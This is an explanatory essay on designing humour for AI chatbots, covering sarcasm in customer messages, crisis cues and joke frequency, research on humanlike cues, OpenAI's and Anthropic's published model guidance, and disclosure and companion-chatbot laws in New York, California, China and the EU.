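If a customer writes "Great, lost my parcel again" to a delivery company's chatbot, a program that relies on the word "great" might treat the complaint as praise and thank her for her feedback.

The chatbot doesn't need to be certain that she is being sarcastic, which helps because sarcasm detectors can produce many false alarms. Her message mentions a lost parcel on either reading, and treating it as a complaint would do almost no harm if she were sincere. The word "again" is more useful, because it suggests an earlier loss that the chatbot should look for. She also doesn't say who lost the parcel. If the delivery record shows that she signed for it, she may have mislaid it herself, and an apology for losing it would be wrong.

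If the company did lose her parcel, a good reply might be: "I'm sorry. This is the second parcel we've lost this year. I can refund you £30 today or send a replacement for Thursday." This shows that the chatbot has understood her without needing to mention her sarcasm.

She might then ask for a joke while she waits. A pun about parcels would do no harm, as long as the refund is already on its way.

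An unprompted joke is riskier. "We're nothing if not consistent" would match the customer's tone, but it is self-defeating humour after a mistake. People reacted badly when a voice assistant tried that, and losing a parcel twice is a more serious mistake than mishearing a song title. If the company wants its chatbot to joke at all, the joke could wait until she confirms that the replacement has arrived.

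Humour is harder to control when a chatbot has a lasting comic personality. If it greets everybody with a joke, it does so before the customer has explained why she is there. The company would have to let the chatbot drop the personality partway through a conversation, or use it only with customers who have no problem to report.

### A film chat, a tutor and a user in crisis

The same four choices come out differently elsewhere.

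| | Film chat | Tutor | User in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ironic remark | "Oh good, another superhero film" | "I'm clearly a genius" | "Cheer up, I'll be out of your way soon" |
| What a literal reading would miss | She wants a different kind of film | He is discouraged | She may be in danger |
| Jokes on request | Yes | Yes, between exercises | Only once she seems safe |
| Unprompted jokes | Yes, about films | A few, but no ironic praise | No |
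| Comic personality | If the user chooses it | A mild one | Suspended |

In the film chat, a mistake does little harm and is easy to correct. If the agent recommends more superhero films, the user will complain and it can try again.

A tutoring agent should avoid ironic praise because students often can't tell whether their answers are right. A student who is told "Brilliant!" after a wrong answer may learn the mistake. A pun that helps students remember a formula doesn't carry this risk, though jokes about rocks did not measurably improve learning in the experiment with the chatbot pupil.

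An agent most needs to recognise humour, and least needs to produce it, when a user is in crisis. If it treats a joking hint at suicide as just a joke, it could miss the only warning. It should ask the user directly whether she is thinking of harming herself and tell her how to reach a crisis line. Even an agent built never to joke needs to recognise such hints and respond this way.

### Setting the style and the amount

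Designers who want jokes have several controls, including the style of humour. They can tell the model to use affiliative humour and avoid aggressive humour, but they should also specify the target, since a sarcastic remark about plants is very different from one about the user.

The strength of the humour is really two settings, how often the agent jokes and how sharp the jokes are. Some people tired of the constant puns in the rock lesson. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of joking in each reply would joke only about twice in 20. But if it chose those replies at random, a user who sent five messages about a death in the family would have a substantial chance of getting at least one joke:

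1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent.

An agent that jokes less often still needs limits on where it jokes. A designer could rule out jokes on subjects such as illness, debt and bereavement, and in text that the user will send to other people. Once a sensitive subject comes up, the agent should stay serious for the rest of the conversation. If a user mentions a funeral and then asks about train times, for example, the second message looks harmless on its own, but a joke would still be inappropriate.

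User settings, such as ChatGPT's preset personalities, let people choose how much humour they want. A simple version would offer no jokes, jokes on request or occasional jokes. The default matters because many people never change a setting. A default of jokes on request would spare users who dislike humour or don't recognise irony, while those who enjoy humour could choose occasional jokes.

Designers can also favour jokes that refer openly to being a machine, like the line about "small I-robots" from Amazon's experimental assistant. But such a joke can still imply that the machine has an inner life. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave, includes an example in which a sad user asks how the model is (OpenAI, 2025). The model could reply that it was "chugging along as always". OpenAI rejected a reply in which cosmic rays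 had been flipping the model's bits and getting it down, because the model would be pretending to have feelings. It also rejected a flat statement that a language model has no feelings, because that was neither natural nor empathetic.

### Adding or removing humanlike cues

Xiao and colleagues distinguish four kinds of humanlike cue, which help to show how humanlike a particular joke makes an agent seem. A stock pun is a weak linguistic cue, not much stronger than "please". A joke that refers back to something the user said twenty messages ago is a stronger linguistic cue, and also a cognitive one, because it suggests memory and planning. A smirking avatar adds a perceptual cue, and an app that sends an unprompted joke every morning adds a behavioural one.

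Xiao and colleagues expect people to want more behavioural cues from a companion than from a tool that completes computer code. The morning joke might therefore suit a companion app but would be a nuisance from a delivery company. They also advise designers to combine humanlike language with clear signals that the agent is not human, and to check regularly how the language affects users' trust.

Other researchers want designers to start by removing humanlike wording. Seekins reports that Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues recommend a functional style over a social one, without unnecessary pleasantries or the appearance of a human identity. The reply about the parcel might then become "Parcel lost. Choose a £30 refund or a replacement on Thursday." This is quick to read and expresses no sympathy, though some customers would find it cold.

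Removing such wording can also conflict with other aims. For example, phrases that express doubt make the agent sound as if it is thinking, but they can also stop users from trusting an answer too much. Abercrombie and colleagues accept that people may personify a system even when its makers have tried to prevent it. They want designers to choose each feature deliberately for its context, not to remove every humanlike feature. Xiao and colleagues recommend something similar, and the two groups differ mainly on whether a designer needs a reason to add a humanlike feature or to leave it out.

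A stricter approach comes from Amelia Glaese and colleagues, whose rules for dialogue systems DeVrio and colleagues summarise. The system should not claim to have a body, relationships, opinions or emotions, or to be human. Applied to jokes, these rules separate cases that look similar:

- "A jab well done" breaks none of them.
- "I couldn't find a train in a railway museum" hints at a body.
- "I was starting to think you'd found another chatbot" hints at a relationship and at jealousy.

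Irony is especially hard to reconcile with the rule against opinions and emotions. Saying "Lovely weather" in a storm implies an opinion of the forecast or the weather. A designer who applied the rule strictly would have to give up irony but could keep most puns.

Myra Cheng, Sunny Yu and Dan Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, turned the idea into a measurement. They use a language model to compare how probable a text would be if a person had said it with how probable it would be if an "it" had. In simplified form, the score is

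log [P(text | a person said it) / P(text | an "it" said it)].

This score resembles the ratio that McCoy and Ullman used for their one-word Turing test. Cheng and her colleagues found that people preferred less humanlike answers in many contexts, and used the score to train a model to write that way without making it less capable. For *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), Cheng and a different team asked people to edit chatbot output to make it less humanlike, then drew partly on those edits to compile a list of possible changes.

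Training against such a score might wrongly remove jokes that remind the user she is talking to software. Nearly all the jokes in a model's training text come from people, so even these could count as humanlike. A designer who wanted to keep Shirley's "small I-robots" joke would have to make an exception for it.

DeVrio and colleagues warn that deciding what sounds human can also dehumanise some people. If companies treat wit as the mark of a human writer, people who write plainly or rarely joke may seem less human.

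### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

Under the heading "Be warm" in the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI directly asked the model to use "context-appropriate humor, playfulness, or gentle wit" and not to take itself too seriously, since it was "a matrix of numbers, after all".

Other parts of the document limited this. By default, the model was supposed to sound like a colleague rather than a close friend. It was not to make unsolicited personal remarks, such as telling a user who wanted a forecast that the day was perfect for her sense of style. OpenAI also rejected, as not subtle enough, a reply suggesting that a user who dreaded Monday bribe himself with a latte and declare a day for comfortable socks. If a user asked for racist jokes, the model was to refuse and offer jokes that weren't racist.

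The request for humour was a weak default, which a user could change without explicitly asking. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that hints in a conversation can change the model's tone, but only an explicit instruction can override its default of truthfulness. Both rules apply to irony, which is a matter of tone but is often literally false. A customer's playful message may invite a playful answer, but any delivery date in that answer must still be correct. OpenAI also says that a request to be roasted should generally outrank the default against abuse, which allows aggressive humour when users ask for it.

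In the same document, OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good. This would count against a comic personality whose only effect was to make conversations longer.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI is retiring most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. The request for gentle wit was an example of such guidance. How much a model jokes should therefore depend more on the user and less on a general instruction to be playful.

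The model can learn those preferences from past conversations and stored memories, so it could adopt a lasting comic personality for a user who enjoyed a few jokes but never chose that personality. Mowshowitz reports that, under the new guidance, the model should use a person's history without generalising too far from it. For example, someone who laughed at jokes while choosing a film may not want any when her parcel goes missing. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) adds that new sections cover following social norms, which could also discourage badly timed jokes.

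The 2025 document told the model, in a section called "Love humanity", not to pretend to be human or to have feelings. It wasn't entirely consistent about feelings, since it also approved of answering a compliment with "it means a lot". Mowshowitz says the update removed that section, and he objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Removing the section doesn't mean OpenAI now lets its models claim to be human. Such a claim would plainly conflict with the value of honesty and transparency. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document, so users may see behaviour that it rules out.

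Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement. Most of it describes considerations for Claude models to weigh, so that they can act well in situations no rule anticipated. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to have fun and play where appropriate, but doesn't specify how much humour or what style. The constitution's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so an obvious joke doesn't count as a lie.

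The rule against claiming to be human is firmer. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes Anthropic telling Claude never to deceive people into thinking they are talking with a person, and never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another AI character. A company can therefore give Claude a new name and a dry wit, but can't have it deny being an AI when a user sincerely asks.

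Because the rule includes the word "sincerely", Claude has to recognise joking to follow it. A user who asks "Are you sure you're not my ex-husband?" is probably joking, but one who asks "wait, are you real?" could be sincere. When the model can't tell, it should answer seriously, because a joking denial could deceive someone, while an unnecessary reminder that it is an AI takes only a moment to read.

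### Laws on disclosure and companion chatbots

OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite these documents at any time. Laws bind the companies more firmly but leave decisions about humour almost entirely to designers. The main rules on humanlike agents concern telling users that they are talking to software, and some add duties for companion products.

| Rule | In force since | Services covered | What users must learn |
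|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | AI companions | They are not talking to a human |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Companion chatbots | The chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would think it was |
| China's interim measures on humanlike interactive services | 15 July 2026 | Services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally | They are talking to an AI |
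| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | 2 August 2026 | AI systems that interact directly with people | They are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious |

New York law defines a companion as a system that remembers earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asks emotional questions that the user didn't prompt, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Joking isn't part of the definition, so an agent that has a strong comic personality but doesn't ask about the user's feelings would probably fall outside the law. California's broader definition covers a system with humanlike responses that can meet a user's social needs, including by showing anthropomorphic features and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Running jokes could help bring an agent within that definition, although a joke alone would not.

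Both state laws exclude chatbots that companies use only for customer service, so neither would cover the delivery company's chatbot. An older California law, in force since 2019, does forbid using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

The companion laws also require reminders. In New York, companies must notify users at the start of a conversation, though they need not do so more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the conversation continues. California requires a reminder every three hours only for users the company knows are minors, and the reminder must also suggest taking a break.

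The duties that most affect humour concern users in crisis. New York and California both forbid companies to run an AI companion without a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, which must include referring users to crisis services. New York requires reasonable efforts to detect such thoughts when users express them. The law makes no exception for remarks made in a joking tone, so a companion that can't recognise dark humour may endanger its users and put its operator at legal risk. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, while in California an injured user can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater.

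Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers far more products, including the delivery chatbot, the film chat and the tutor. Providers must design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. Humour can make it harder to rely on that exception, and so make a notice more necessary, because a chatbot with a human first name and quick, dry answers may be less obviously artificial than one with a robot icon and stock replies.

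The notice must also be clear, so a designer shouldn't make it ironic. If a chatbot introduced itself as "definitely a real person, honest", it would tell users who missed the joke the opposite of what the law requires. A playful notice can still state the fact, as in "I'm an AI, so I've never waited in for a parcel."

Article 50 is the only one of these four rules that mentions a form of humour, satire. People who use AI to make deepfakes (realistic but false images, sound or video) normally have to disclose that they are artificial. If a deepfake is part of an evidently satirical work, they must still disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. This would apply to a spoof video of a politician, but not to a chatbot's sarcastic remark about the weather.

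China's measures target emotional dependence more than users mistaking AI for a person. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It also barred providers from designing their products with the goal of replacing people's social contact or encouraging addiction. Occasional puns in a chat about films would be unlikely to break such a rule, but a companion that used private jokes and teasing to keep a lonely user from logging off would be much harder to defend.
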